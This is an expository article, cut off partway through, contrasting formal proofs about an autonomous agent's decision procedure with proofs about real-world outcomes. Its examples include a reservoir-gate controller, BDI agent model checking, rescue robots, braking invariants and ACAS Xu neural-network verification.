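# Proving properties of an agent's decision procedure versus proving properties of outcomes

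## Agents, criteria and formal proof

A decision proof is a formal proof that an artificial agent always picks the action that ranks best by a stated rule, given what the agent believes. An outcome proof is a formal proof about what happens after the agent acts, for example that two aircraft never collide or that a reservoir never floods the town below it.

People who want safe machines usually care about outcomes, but proofs about decisions are often easier to get because an engineer can write one without describing the weather, the road or the river. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) use this advantage in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, where they verify the choices an agent makes given its beliefs. They describe the resulting guarantees as "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". Proving that the decisions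 have the intended effects requires further premises about the machine and the world.

### Agents, beliefs and criteria

In the loosest sense, an agent is a computational entity that makes its own decisions. Dennis and colleagues reserve the term "rational agent" for an agent with explicit reasons for its choices. Its programmers typically write these reasons as beliefs, goals and plans.

One example of an agent is a program that controls the gate of a reservoir. Its actions are the options it has at a given moment, which are to hold the water back or open the gate. Its beliefs are the information it stores about the world, such as a 5% chance of a storm tonight. Calling this information a belief doesn't imply that the agent is conscious or that the information is complete or correct. A world model is a description of the environment that predicts the result of each action, for example that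 the river will overflow the dam if the agent holds the water back through a storm. The agent may contain a world model, the engineers who verify the agent may have a separate one, and the two models may differ.

A criterion is the rule by which the agent ranks its options. The standard one is expected utility. A utility function gives every consequence a number, with higher numbers for better consequences, and a probability function gives every possible state of the world a number between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible consequences, each multiplied by the probability of the state that produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning the choice of means to given ends. It sets out four challenges to the theory: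 infinite or unbounded value, goods that no common scale can rank, probabilities too vague for a single number, and aversion to risk.

An engineer can prove that a program meets a decision criterion even if philosophers have not settled that dispute, as long as the criterion is precise enough to write as a formula. For example, the proof could show that the program maximises expected utility, minimises its worst possible loss, or never picks an option it classifies as unsafe.

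The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality. The theory concerns how an agent's attitudes fit together, and sets aside whether its beliefs are reasonable and its desires appropriate. An agent with absurd beliefs and a terrible goal can therefore maximise expected utility in every choice.

### What a formal proof is

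A formal proof starts from axioms (statements accepted without proof) and definitions. Every later line must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, also requires exhaustive checking, down to the foundations of mathematics. Such proofs have so many steps that people generally check them with software called a proof assistant. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

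The part of a proof assistant that checks proofs can be small. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) describes a simple proof checker as a program that takes a finished proof and confirms that each step follows by a specified rule. The checker does not search or use heuristics, though whoever found the proof may have done both. Suppose the first two lines of a proof are "if the gate is open, the water falls" and "the gate is open". The checker will accept "the water falls" as the third line. It compares only the forms of the three sentences, so it would accept the third line even if the gate were closed.

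This arrangement lets people use proofs that they have no reason to trust in advance. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe Lean's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs, and they consider it a natural fit for mathematics done with AI. By Hales's account, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and because the kernel checks the proof, nobody has to read those lines to believe the theorem.

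Pollack splits the problem of believing a machine-checked proof into two questions. The first is whether the file is a derivation in the given logic, which is a formal question that a machine can answer. The second is whether the derived formula means what people claim it means. No machine can settle this informal question, because it compares a formula with a claim in ordinary language. A human therefore has to read the outstanding assumptions, the statement, and every definition the statement depends on.

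*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example of how this can go wrong. It prints two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the lines as a well-formed statement and would reject only a purported proof.

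A competent reader can spot a mistake in two lines, but the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial definitions carefully. A simpler risk is that the code states a different theorem from the paper's. Of 290 OpenAI results published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 have code that does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

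*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that an AI translating a written argument into Lean can alter its meaning until the result compiles. Its main example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where it finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. In such a case the Lean theorem is still proved, but the check gives no support to the written argument.

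The same applies to proofs about agents. If engineers define "flood" as water above the ten-metre mark, the checker will certify a theorem about water above that mark, which may not cover everything people mean by a flood.

Axioms make a proof conditional, as definitions do. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how to print the list of axioms on which a theorem rests. Three belong to Lean's standard logic. Users may declare others, and a theorem that rests on them is valid only relative to them. An assumption such as "the gate opens within two minutes of the command" can enter a proof as one of these declared axioms. The checker records the assumption but does not test whether it is true of the actual gate.

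A formal proof is also only as reliable as the program that checks it. In July 2026 a programming bug led Lean's kernel to accept a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. One response is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people, in the hope that no two share a bug. Another is to prove the checker itself correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October Lean came with a kernel called con-leche that had been proved consistent, in the sense that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory. A few weeks later, mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as its creator recounts in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Yet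 con-leche's own proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program may have bugs. Work of this kind therefore still rests on assumptions, though they are fewer and better understood.

### Model checking

Formal verification applies these ideas to machines. The engineer writes a specification, a formal statement of what the system should do, and then shows that a formal description of the system satisfies it. Dennis and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. In deduction, the engineer describes the system as a logical formula and proves that this formula implies the specification. In model checking, the engineer builds an executable model of the system, and a program called a model checker checks every possible run of the model against the specification. If a run breaks the specification, the checker can return it as a counterexample,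 which the engineer can use to look for the fault.

*Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) illustrates the usual steps for verifying an agent's decision-making program, in this case one written in the agent language vGOAL. Software first converts the program into a transition system, a map of all the states the program can reach and the moves between them. It then encodes the map for an existing model checker, NuSMV, which tests properties such as "no run ever reaches this state". When the moves carry probabilities, the map becomes a Markov chain, and a different checker, Storm, computes how likely a property is to hold. The experiments used a real logistics system with three mobile robots. The paper lists the difficulty of translating an agent program faithfully into a model as one obstacle to this kind of work, since results from an inaccurate model may not apply to the original program.

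A program model checker such as Java Pathfinder skips the translation by using a modified virtual machine to run the actual code down every path it could take. Dennis and colleagues favour this approach where it is feasible because it verifies the program itself, but they note that it is typically much slower.

### The two claims as formulas

Let b stand for a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. Let π(b) be the action the agent chooses when its beliefs are b, and let EU(a | b) be the expected utility of action a, computed from the utility function U with the probabilities in b. A decision proof for an expected-utility agent establishes:

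> For every belief state b and every available action a: EU(π(b) | b) ≥ EU(a | b).

An outcome proof has another shape. Let E be a class of environments, and let a run be the whole sequence of states that unfolds as the agent and an environment act on each other. Let φ be a property of runs, such as "the town never floods". The claim is:

> For every environment e in E and every run r of the agent in e: r satisfies φ.

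The decision formula ranges over belief states, including false ones, and has no symbol for the actual state of the world. It also takes U as given. The outcome formula ranges over environments and need not contain U or b, so an agent that avoids floods by luck or by a crude fixed rule satisfies it just as a careful reasoner does.

A proof can cover only the mathematical objects in E, not the real river. Deciding whether any of those objects behaves like the real river takes observation and judgement. Pollack makes the general point that engineers verify hardware and software against a model of the physical world, and that no such model is ever complete.

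For agents that reason with yes-or-no beliefs, a pair of formulas without numbers makes the same distinction. Dennis and colleagues write the outcome claim as □¬bad, where □ means "at all future moments" and ¬ means "not". They replace it with □**B**¬bad, where **B** means "the agent believes that". They gloss the new formula as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but the formula requires more than that. The agent must believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening, so an agent with no opinion would fit the gloss but fail the formula.

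### A worked example: the reservoir gate

Suppose the gate controller faces the following utilities, with invented numbers. Stored water is worth a little, and a storm when the reservoir is full is a disaster.

| Action | No storm | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the water | +10 | −100 |
| Open the gate | 0 | 0 |

If the controller assigns probability p to a storm, the expected utility of holding is 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. Opening has utility 0 whatever the weather. Holding is therefore better when p is below 1/11 (about 0.091), opening is better when p is above it, and the two are equal when p is 1/11.

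Suppose the program holds when p is below 1/11 and opens otherwise. The algebra in the previous paragraph proves, without using any facts about rain, that this rule makes the correct decision for every p from 0 to 1. If the controller stored p in whole percentages, a model checker could also verify the rule without such facts, by checking all 101 belief states. Holding is correct from 0% to 9%, and opening is correct from 10% up.

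The controller assigns a probability of 0.05 to a storm tonight. It computes an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 for holding and 0 for opening, so it holds. If the true probability is 0.2, the expected value of holding is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Over a hundred such nights, the operators should expect to gain 800 from eighty quiet nights and lose 2,000 from twenty storms. The decision proof is correct even though the expected result is a net loss of 1,200.

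The controller's error leads to a wrong decision only when its belief and the truth fall on opposite sides of 1/11. A controller that believed 0.1 when the truth was 0.2 would be off by a factor of two and would still open the gate, as it would if its belief were correct.

An outcome proof would have to show that the town never floods, assuming that a flood happens exactly when a storm comes while the gate is closed. If E contains every combination of forecast and weather, this claim is false, and a model checker would return a counterexample such as a storm that comes after a forecast of 0.05, with the gate closed. The claim would be false even if the forecast probabilities were perfectly accurate, because a storm would still come on about one in twenty nights with a 5% forecast, and the controller is designed to keep the gate closed on those nights. The engineers could prove the claim if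 they restricted E to environments in which the forecast reaches at least 1/11 before every storm, but that restriction is a substantial assumption about meteorology that the proof does not support.

A controller that always opens the gate would have an outcome proof over the full class E, but it would fail the decision proof at p = 0.05, where opening the gate gives up 4.5 with no benefit.

The original controller can still fail the town in three ways, even though its decision proof is sound. The machine may not execute the program as written, the probability the controller acts on may be wrong, and the figures +10 and −100 may not reflect what the townspeople want.

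## Proving what an agent tries to do

Two groups of researchers came to proofs about an agent's decisions for different reasons. One was thinking about future machines that would be more capable than people and whose actions nobody could list in advance. The other was writing software for robots and satellites and wanted to verify it without modelling everything around the machine.

### The argument from Deep Blue

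Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed his positions on AI in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). He hoped for a "Friendly AI" whose values would remain stable and good for humanity through as many as a billion rewrites of its own code. He had in mind a guarantee about the AI's "internal search criterion for actions, rather than external consequences".

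The post doesn't defend its positions, but Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue for this one in a book chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Their argument starts with a toaster. Its designer imagines a slice of bread, works out how the bread will react to the heating element, and builds the machine accordingly. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designer's mind and isn't represented anywhere in the toaster. Cloth put in the slot may catch fire, because the designer planned for bread. Engineers make a nuclear reactor safe in much the same way, by foreseeing events such as a failed valve and making each one harmless.

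The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not have stored a move for every position, because chess has far too many. A table of moves they considered good would also have played no better than they did, and they were not champions. They therefore gave up the ability to predict the program's moves, but they had good reason to believe that its moves would tend to lead to positions that count as won under the rules of chess. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this a "non-local criterion of optimality". It is non-local because it concerns where a move leads many turns later.

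The chapter then considers an AI that acts in many domains, including situations that neither its designers nor its users foresaw. No list of good behaviours could cover them all, so the specification has to be something like "an action whose consequences do not harm people". An engineer can build that specification into a system only if the system predicts the consequences of its own actions. A toaster cannot be designed this way because it cannot predict the effects of toasting. An engineer might inspect the design of a more sophisticated machine and verify that it searches for solutions people would call ethical, without knowing which solution it will find. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that engineers will have to verify "what the system is trying to do", because they cannot verify its behaviour in every context.

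They admit that this sounds like an engineer who promises that an aeroplane's design is very safe but has no idea whether it will fly by flapping its wings or filling itself with helium. They add that such a promise is worth something only if it comes from a procedure that would not call an unsafe AI safe.

The chess example makes the argument look stronger than it is. Deep Blue's world model was the rules of chess, which are complete and exact, so a line of play that wins on the program's internal board also wins on the real one. Its programmers also had a settled definition of winning. An AI that searches for harmless actions in the physical world may predict the consequences wrongly or work from a poor definition of harm, and a proof about its search would not rule out either mistake.

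MIRI later made a similar point in response to critics, who often accused Yudkowsky of promising a "provably friendly" AI. In *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), MIRI wrote that he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, which would raise confidence in its friendliness, not proofs about its behaviour in the physical world. A note added a year later lists passages that may have caused the confusion, including Yudkowsky's call for "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications".

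According to the post, no AI can be provably friendly in the strongest sense, because nobody can be certain that a formal specification of friendliness includes everything people care about or that a complex proof is free of errors. The post compares this with cryptography, where attackers have broken systems that came with security proofs.

The case for seeking proofs anyway rests partly on a 2005 message by Yudkowsky, which the post quotes. If the axioms are consistent, a ten-thousand-step proof is as reliable as a ten-step proof, because the steps are not independent sources of failure. By contrast, if an AI rewrote itself ten thousand times and each rewrite had an independent 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance of all of them being safe would be about 1 in 22,000. MIRI concludes that a friendly AI with a correctness proof might work and one without a proof definitely won't. The post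 supports the first claim well but offers little support for the second.

### Verifying beliefs instead of facts

MIRI suggests in a footnote to its post that early general AIs may have several layers, with only the top layer built to allow correctness proofs. It cites the computer scientist Michael Fisher, who was already working with Louise Dennis and others to verify smaller machines with this structure.

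The lecture slides *Verifiable Autonomy* (Fisher, 2015) describe systems in which a rational agent makes the high-level choices and ordinary control software carries them out. Fisher compares the agent to a pilot and the control software to an autopilot. The autopilot keeps the aircraft level and on course, while the pilot decides where to go and what to do in an emergency. In an unmanned aircraft, the agent takes over the pilot's job. Fisher proposes to verify this agent, and so to establish what the system "tries to do and why it decided to try".

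Programmers write such an agent in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, an approach known as BDI. Desires are long-term goals, and intentions are the goals the agent is currently pursuing. The program also contains plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. For example, a rescue robot may have a plan that is triggered when it acquires the goal of freeing someone. If the robot believes that it has reached the person and that rubble is still in the way, it lifts the rubble.

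Dennis and Fisher's model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), extends Java Pathfinder to inspect these data stores. In its language, **B** f is true when f follows from the agent's stored beliefs, and **I** f is true when f is a goal that the agent has selected a plan to achieve. A machine can therefore check claims about what the agent believes or intends, because they are claims about the contents of a program's memory.

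Dennis and colleagues replace the safety property □¬bad with □**B**¬bad. They make the same change to liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. The property ◇good, where ◇ means "at some future moment", becomes ◇**B** good, which states that the agent eventually believes the good thing has happened.

They give two main reasons for the change. A model of a machine and its surroundings contains many assumptions about the world, which can be so hard to see in the code that even the model's writers lose track of them. The agent's own reasoning is also much simpler than the physics around it. The agent rarely uses exact sensor readings and relies instead on signals from other software, such as whether the fuel pressure has dropped below a threshold. A checker can explore every combination of a few yes-or-no signals, but not every possible pressure.

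Their method has five steps:

1. Write the agent, or a model of it, and describe every input it can receive and every output it can produce.
2. Model check the agent in a very loose environment that may send it any of those inputs at any time. This establishes some property φ of the agent.
3. Where assumptions about the environment are available, write them as logical statements and combine them with φ to derive further properties.
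4. If the agent changes, revise step 1. If knowledge of the environment improves, revise step 3.
5. For a team of agents, check each one separately and then combine the results by deduction.

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis illustrates the second step with an agent that has only two plans. It stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows the path if it believes there is one. The property to verify is that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop. The agent may or may not have each belief, so there are four cases, and whether the property holds depends on which plan takes priority.

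| The agent believes there is | If stopping has priority | If path-following has priority |
|---|---|---|
| neither | no action | no action |
| an obstacle | stops | stops |
| a path | follows the path | follows the path |
| an obstacle and a path | stops | follows the path, so the property fails |

Dennis reports that this is typical of the errors the method finds. Programmers tend to handle each event correctly on its own and overlook what happens when several occur at once.

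### A rescue robot and a satellite

In a longer example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person trapped under rubble, and it can detect the person only from the same square. Whenever the robot requests sensor data, the environment reports at random either that the robot sees a human or that it does not, and the model checker explores both possibilities. Dennis and colleagues verified that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square. The third step turns this result about the robot's beliefs into a result about the world.

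To prove that the robot really finds the person, they add three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees a human exactly when it is in the human's square.
- The robot believes it is in a given square exactly when it is in that square.
- The human stays in one square.

To prove this, suppose the robot never believes it sees the human. By the verified property, it will eventually believe it is in the human's square. Its beliefs about its location are correct, so it will really be there. Its sensors are also correct, so it will then believe it sees the human, which contradicts the supposition. The robot must therefore see the human at some point, and at that point the two are in the same square. An automatic theorem prover confirmed the result.

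The three assumptions are bridging premises, which are needed to get from a decision proof to a claim about real outcomes. If the human can crawl from square to square, the proof fails, because the robot may keep searching squares that the human has just left. The premise about location would also be false on a physical robot during every move, because the robot's program records its new location just before it sends the command to move.

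Dennis and colleagues also applied the method to a satellite controller that its developers had already tested in simulation and on laboratory hardware. Model checking still revealed gaps in the program, such as the lack of a suitable plan for a thruster that broke again after a successful repair. Checking took 10 seconds and covered 33 states when no thruster could fail, but took 1 hour and 19 minutes and covered 16,609 states when any of the three could. For a stronger property, the team had to let only one thruster fail, because the full version was too large to check in a reasonable time.

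In MIRI's 2014 interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher says that proof does not scale well, which limits how much of a machine the method can cover. He therefore wants to keep the agent as small as possible, and hopes to describe it in perhaps a hundred or a thousand rules. Separate modules do the planning, and the agent chooses among their plans.

In this design, the search takes place mostly outside the part that engineers verify, whereas search was central to Deep Blue. By Bostrom and Yudkowsky's standard, the agent with two plans is closer to a toaster than to Deep Blue, since its designers listed every belief it could have and chose a response to each. Dennis and Fisher proved properties of small, handwritten programs. Their results do not show that anyone could produce the proof Yudkowsky wanted, which concerns a machine that searches far more widely.

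### Checking the assumptions while the machine runs

Engineers can make model checking faster by ruling out inputs they don't expect to occur, but they may be wrong about which inputs those are. Dennis describes an experiment on this problem with a cruise-control agent that receives four signals: accelerating is safe, the car has reached the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. Without restrictions, the checker has to consider all 16 combinations of these signals each time the car acts.

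The researchers then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once. If these assumptions apply to each set of signals, 10 of the 16 combinations remain. The researchers wanted to verify that once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe again or that it is braking.

| Environment | States | Time (minutes) |
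|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted inputs | 4,906 | 32:17 |
| Inputs limited by the assumptions | 1,677 | 8:22 |

The assumptions cut the number of states to about a third and the time to about a quarter. The researchers wrote them as a "trace expression", a formal description of the sequences of events that may occur. Software used this description to generate both the restricted environment for the model checker and a runtime monitor, a program that watches the deployed system and signals when an assumption is violated. Because both come from the same description, the monitor tests exactly what the proof assumed.

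To test the monitor, the researchers removed the agent's ability to override a driver who tried to accelerate when it was unsafe. The altered program failed the check with unrestricted inputs but passed with restricted inputs, because the assumptions ruled out such a driver. The researchers then ran it in a motorway simulation in which the driver could accelerate at any time. The monitor detected that the assumption was false and issued a warning.

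Dennis leaves open what the system should do after a warning. It could record the event, hand control to a human or switch to a fail-safe mode. This kind of monitor can also miss errors, because it checks signals that other software has already extracted from the sensor data. If a faulty sensor indicates that it is safe to accelerate when another car is close ahead, and the driver accelerates, the monitor gives no warning because the signals fit the assumptions.

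### Combining proofs about different parts

A proof about the agent is more useful when engineers can combine it with proofs about the rest of the machine. Dennis and colleagues did this with an earlier cruise-control agent. Other researchers had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that involve both software and continuous motion, to prove that cars on a motorway never collide if they obey certain rules. One rule is that a car may accelerate only when it is a safe distance behind the car in front. Dennis and colleagues verified that their agent never accelerates unless it believes the distance is safe, even though it has other aims, such as driving at the speed limit. Their check does not repeat the collision proof, and it assumes that other software calculates the safe distance correctly.

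Timing is the difficulty in Dennis's account of vehicle platoons, in which cars automatically follow a lead vehicle. AJPF cannot express a requirement such as "within ten seconds", so the researchers also used UppAal, a model checker that can. Each tool checked one part of the system in detail and used a simplified version of the part the other checked. The researchers proved that such results can be combined into one theorem about the whole system.

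AJPF showed that a car never starts to join the platoon unless it believes the leader has confirmed the request. UppAal showed that when a car receives a confirmation, the vehicle behind the gap has already increased its distance from the one in front. Together these results suggest that a car never joins before there is space for it, provided that it never believes a confirmation has arrived when none has.

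Dennis and her colleagues wrote a contract for each module of a rescue rover, stating what the module assumes and guarantees. They derived properties of the whole rover from these contracts by logic, and argued that each module meets its contract using whichever tool suited it. One module is an agent that chooses where the rover goes next. Its contract requires it to pick the charging station when the battery is low, and otherwise the place with the strongest heat signal. The contract covers any set of places, but the researchers verified the agent only for particular positions built into the test environment. The derivation therefore covers more cases than the verification of this agent.

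### False and missing beliefs

An obvious objection to this approach is that a badly misinformed agent can pass verification. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out that a program proved to meet the right specification may still behave unsafely when its information about the world is false. For example, Dennis and colleagues verified that the rescue robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found the human or that the area is empty. That property still holds if the robot's sensor is broken and it visits all nine squares, concludes that the area is empty and leaves the person under the rubble.

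An agent with no relevant beliefs can pass too, depending on how the engineers write the property. AJPF's language applies **B** only to simple statements that do not contain "not", so an engineer cannot enter **B**¬bad directly. One substitute is "the agent does not believe that something bad is happening", which is true of a machine with no sensors. Similarly, the conditional property "if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop" is true of an agent that never notices obstacles.

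The cruise-control property avoids this problem because it requires a positive belief before a risky action. A car that accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe will not accelerate if it has no information, though it may still accelerate at an unsafe distance if its information is wrong.

Dennis and colleagues aim to show that an agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, which they consider the most crucial part of verifying complex decision-making. This part also matters most when a machine replaces a human operator, because the question is then whether the agent would make the same decisions as the human given the same information. If engineers have verified the agent's choices and an accident still happens, they can look for the cause in the agent's beliefs, the hardware or unforeseen effects of its actions.

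Explicit beliefs also make it easier to find out what went wrong. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a robot for inspecting nuclear waste stores that records its sensor data, its beliefs and the plans they trigger. If an operator asked why it went to waypoint C instead of B, it could answer that it believed an obstacle was on the way to B, and show a picture of the supposed obstacle. The researchers had not yet built the design.

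The method also makes the remaining assumptions easy to see. The theorem about the rescue robot includes the explicit assumption that the human does not move, so readers can object that trapped people sometimes do. In a large simulation, the same assumption might be hidden in the code.

This is a good defence of the method as one part of a safety case. Making a premise explicit makes it easier to test, but no more likely to be true. Dennis and colleagues want to replace some of their premises with probabilities. For example, if sensors and actions each work correctly 98% of the time, they hope to prove that in 97% of cases the agent never comes to believe that it is in a bad situation. That conclusion would still be about the agent's beliefs, not its actual situation. The defence also relies on programmers having labelled the agent's beliefs, which they have not done in a trained neural network.

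### Recent applications

Researchers still use the method mainly for small agents that supervise more complicated software. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Dennis and Fisher attended, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. According to the report, rule-based agents are often easier to verify, but machine learning typically scales better.

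In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) added a verified agent to a wheeled inspection robot for nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and the agent's only job is to stop it when a laser scanner detects an obstacle within five centimetres. Using the model checker AJPF, they proved that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped.

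This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. The agent has a single plan, which sends the command to stop and then adds "stopped" to the agent's beliefs. No sensor has to confirm that the wheels have stopped turning, so the property would be true even if the command had no effect. The original requirement was also that the robot stop immediately, but AJPF cannot express time limits, so "immediately" became "eventually". A robot moving at half a metre per second travels five centimetres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

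Benjumea and colleagues therefore add other evidence. They used the verification language Dafny to prove that the component between the navigation software and the wheels sends a speed of zero whenever the agent has requested a stop. The proof covers a simplified model of the component, which the team wrote in Python. In laboratory tests, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time. They caution that stopping can be unsafe, for instance next to a hazard. In their prototype, the agent and the navigation software share one laser scanner, so a single fault could give both wrong data.

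*Safe-ROS* verifies what an agent does with its beliefs, whereas *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) does not rely on the planner's beliefs, because the planner is a large AI model that may hallucinate. A separate program keeps a record of the robot's situation and updates it only from physical measurements. Before any irreversible action, it checks the action's preconditions against the record. The paper proves that, whatever the planner's beliefs are, the robot never starts an irreversible action unless the action's preconditions are true in the real world. The planner's mistakes can still lead to reversible actions, which waste a limited amount of time.

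This theorem goes further than a decision proof because it is about the actual state of the world, although it covers only the moment when an action starts. It also needs stronger premises, namely that the measurements taken after each action are correct and that nothing relevant changes between the last reading and the start of the next action. If moon dust made a sensor return a wrong value, that would violate the first premise, and the robot could then take an irreversible step based on false information.

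## Proving what happens inside a model of the physical world

The theorem about the lunar robot covers only the moment when an action starts. To prove that nothing bad happens afterwards, engineers must describe how the machine and its surroundings move. For cars and aircraft, they can often take the equations from ordinary mechanics, and an outcome proof then covers every run the equations allow.

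### Programs that contain physics

A hybrid system is a mathematical model that combines the step-by-step decisions of a computer with continuous motion. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) explains how to write one as a program that runs in a loop. The controller chooses an action, the positions and speeds change according to differential equations, and after a short time the controller chooses again. The model can leave some choices open, such as whether the car ahead brakes, and the proof must then cover every option.

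The loop can repeat any number of times, so nobody can check the runs one by one. Engineers instead look for an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout, and prove three things:

1. The invariant is true at the start.
2. If it is true before a pass through the loop, it is still true afterwards, whichever options the model takes.
3. Whenever it is true, the system is safe.

Platzer's example is a ball dropped from height H, which should never bounce higher than H. The main part of the invariant is 2gx = 2gH − v², where x is the ball's height, v its speed and g the strength of gravity. Because v² cannot be negative, x cannot exceed H. KeYmaera X, the successor to the theorem prover KeYmaera, checks proofs of this kind. Its trusted core has fewer than 2,000 lines of code, although the prover normally relies on other software for arithmetic.

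### A worked example: braking for a wall

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at speed v. Its brakes can slow it by b metres per second every second, and its reaction time t is the longest gap between two decisions by the controller. The car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, and it may travel another vt metres before the controller reacts. The safe distance is therefore vt + v²/(2b).

If the distance d to the wall is at least the safe distance, the controller keeps the car's speed constant until the next decision. Otherwise, it brakes. The invariant is that the car always has room to stop, that is, d ≥ v²/2b.

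- **At the start:** the engineers assume that the car begins with room to stop.
- **If the car keeps its speed:** it started with at least vt + v²/2b metres and uses up at most vt, so at least v²/2b remains.
- **If the car brakes for s seconds:** it travels vs − bs²/2 metres, and its speed drops to v − bs. Its new stopping distance is (v − bs)²/2b, which equals v²/2b − (vs − bs²/2). The distance to the wall and the stopping distance have shrunk by the same amount, so the car still has room to stop.

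Since v²/2b is never negative, d is never negative either, and the car can touch the wall only at speed zero.

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with b = 10 and t = 0.5, the safe distance is 15 + 45 = 60 metres. The proof assumes that:

- the wall stays where it is, and nothing appears in front of it;
- the sensors report distance and speed exactly;
- the controller makes a decision at least every half second, and the car does not speed up in between;
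- the brakes act at once and always slow the car by at least 10 metres per second every second.

Suppose that rain halves the braking to 5 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the controller checks at exactly 60 metres, keeps its speed for half a second and starts to brake at 45 metres. The car now needs 90 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 21 metres per second. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes braking of 10 metres per second squared.

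Platzer jokes that renaming the file "bouncing-ball" to "car" and proving its model safe wouldn't make any car safer. The model isn't accurate even for balls, because it assumes that they lose no speed when they bounce.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The braking controller is one line long, but proofs become much harder when the controller is a neural network, a function with many numerical weights that a computer has adjusted to fit examples. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing. Its output is either advice to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or a notice that the aircraft is clear of conflict.

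The designers first stored the advice in a table. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the table takes up over 2 gigabytes, which is too large for older aircraft electronics, while a proposed replacement takes up about 3 megabytes. The replacement consists of 45 neural networks that approximate the table, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude.

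Researchers began with open-loop properties, which concern a single response of a network. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, cite an early example, that the network commands a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 regions of possible inputs. The proofs rule out every wrong advisory in 125 of these regions and some wrong advisories in the other 52.

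These proofs do not show that the aircraft stay apart. A turn sensible now may lead to a bad position ten seconds later, and the network may change its advice in the meantime. To rule out collisions, researchers have to analyse the closed loop, in which each advisory affects where the aircraft go and their new positions become the network's next input.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) did this for two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. According to Bak and Tran, the analysis of the horizontal system fixed both aircraft's speeds and still took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran wanted a proof for the original networks at every speed in their operating range.

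### How Bak and Tran searched for collisions

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. These assumptions favour the system, so they would weaken a proof of safety. They make a counterexample more convincing, because the failure can't be attributed to sensor error, a late or inexact response, or an erratic intruder.

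By a collision they mean that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude, which aviation engineers call a near mid-air collision. Their method works backwards from there:

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network, so that it can receive only a finite number of inputs.
2. Divide all possible collisions into small groups. The first attempt had 1,267,200 of them.
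3. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and run the networks to find out which of those positions would have produced the necessary advisory.
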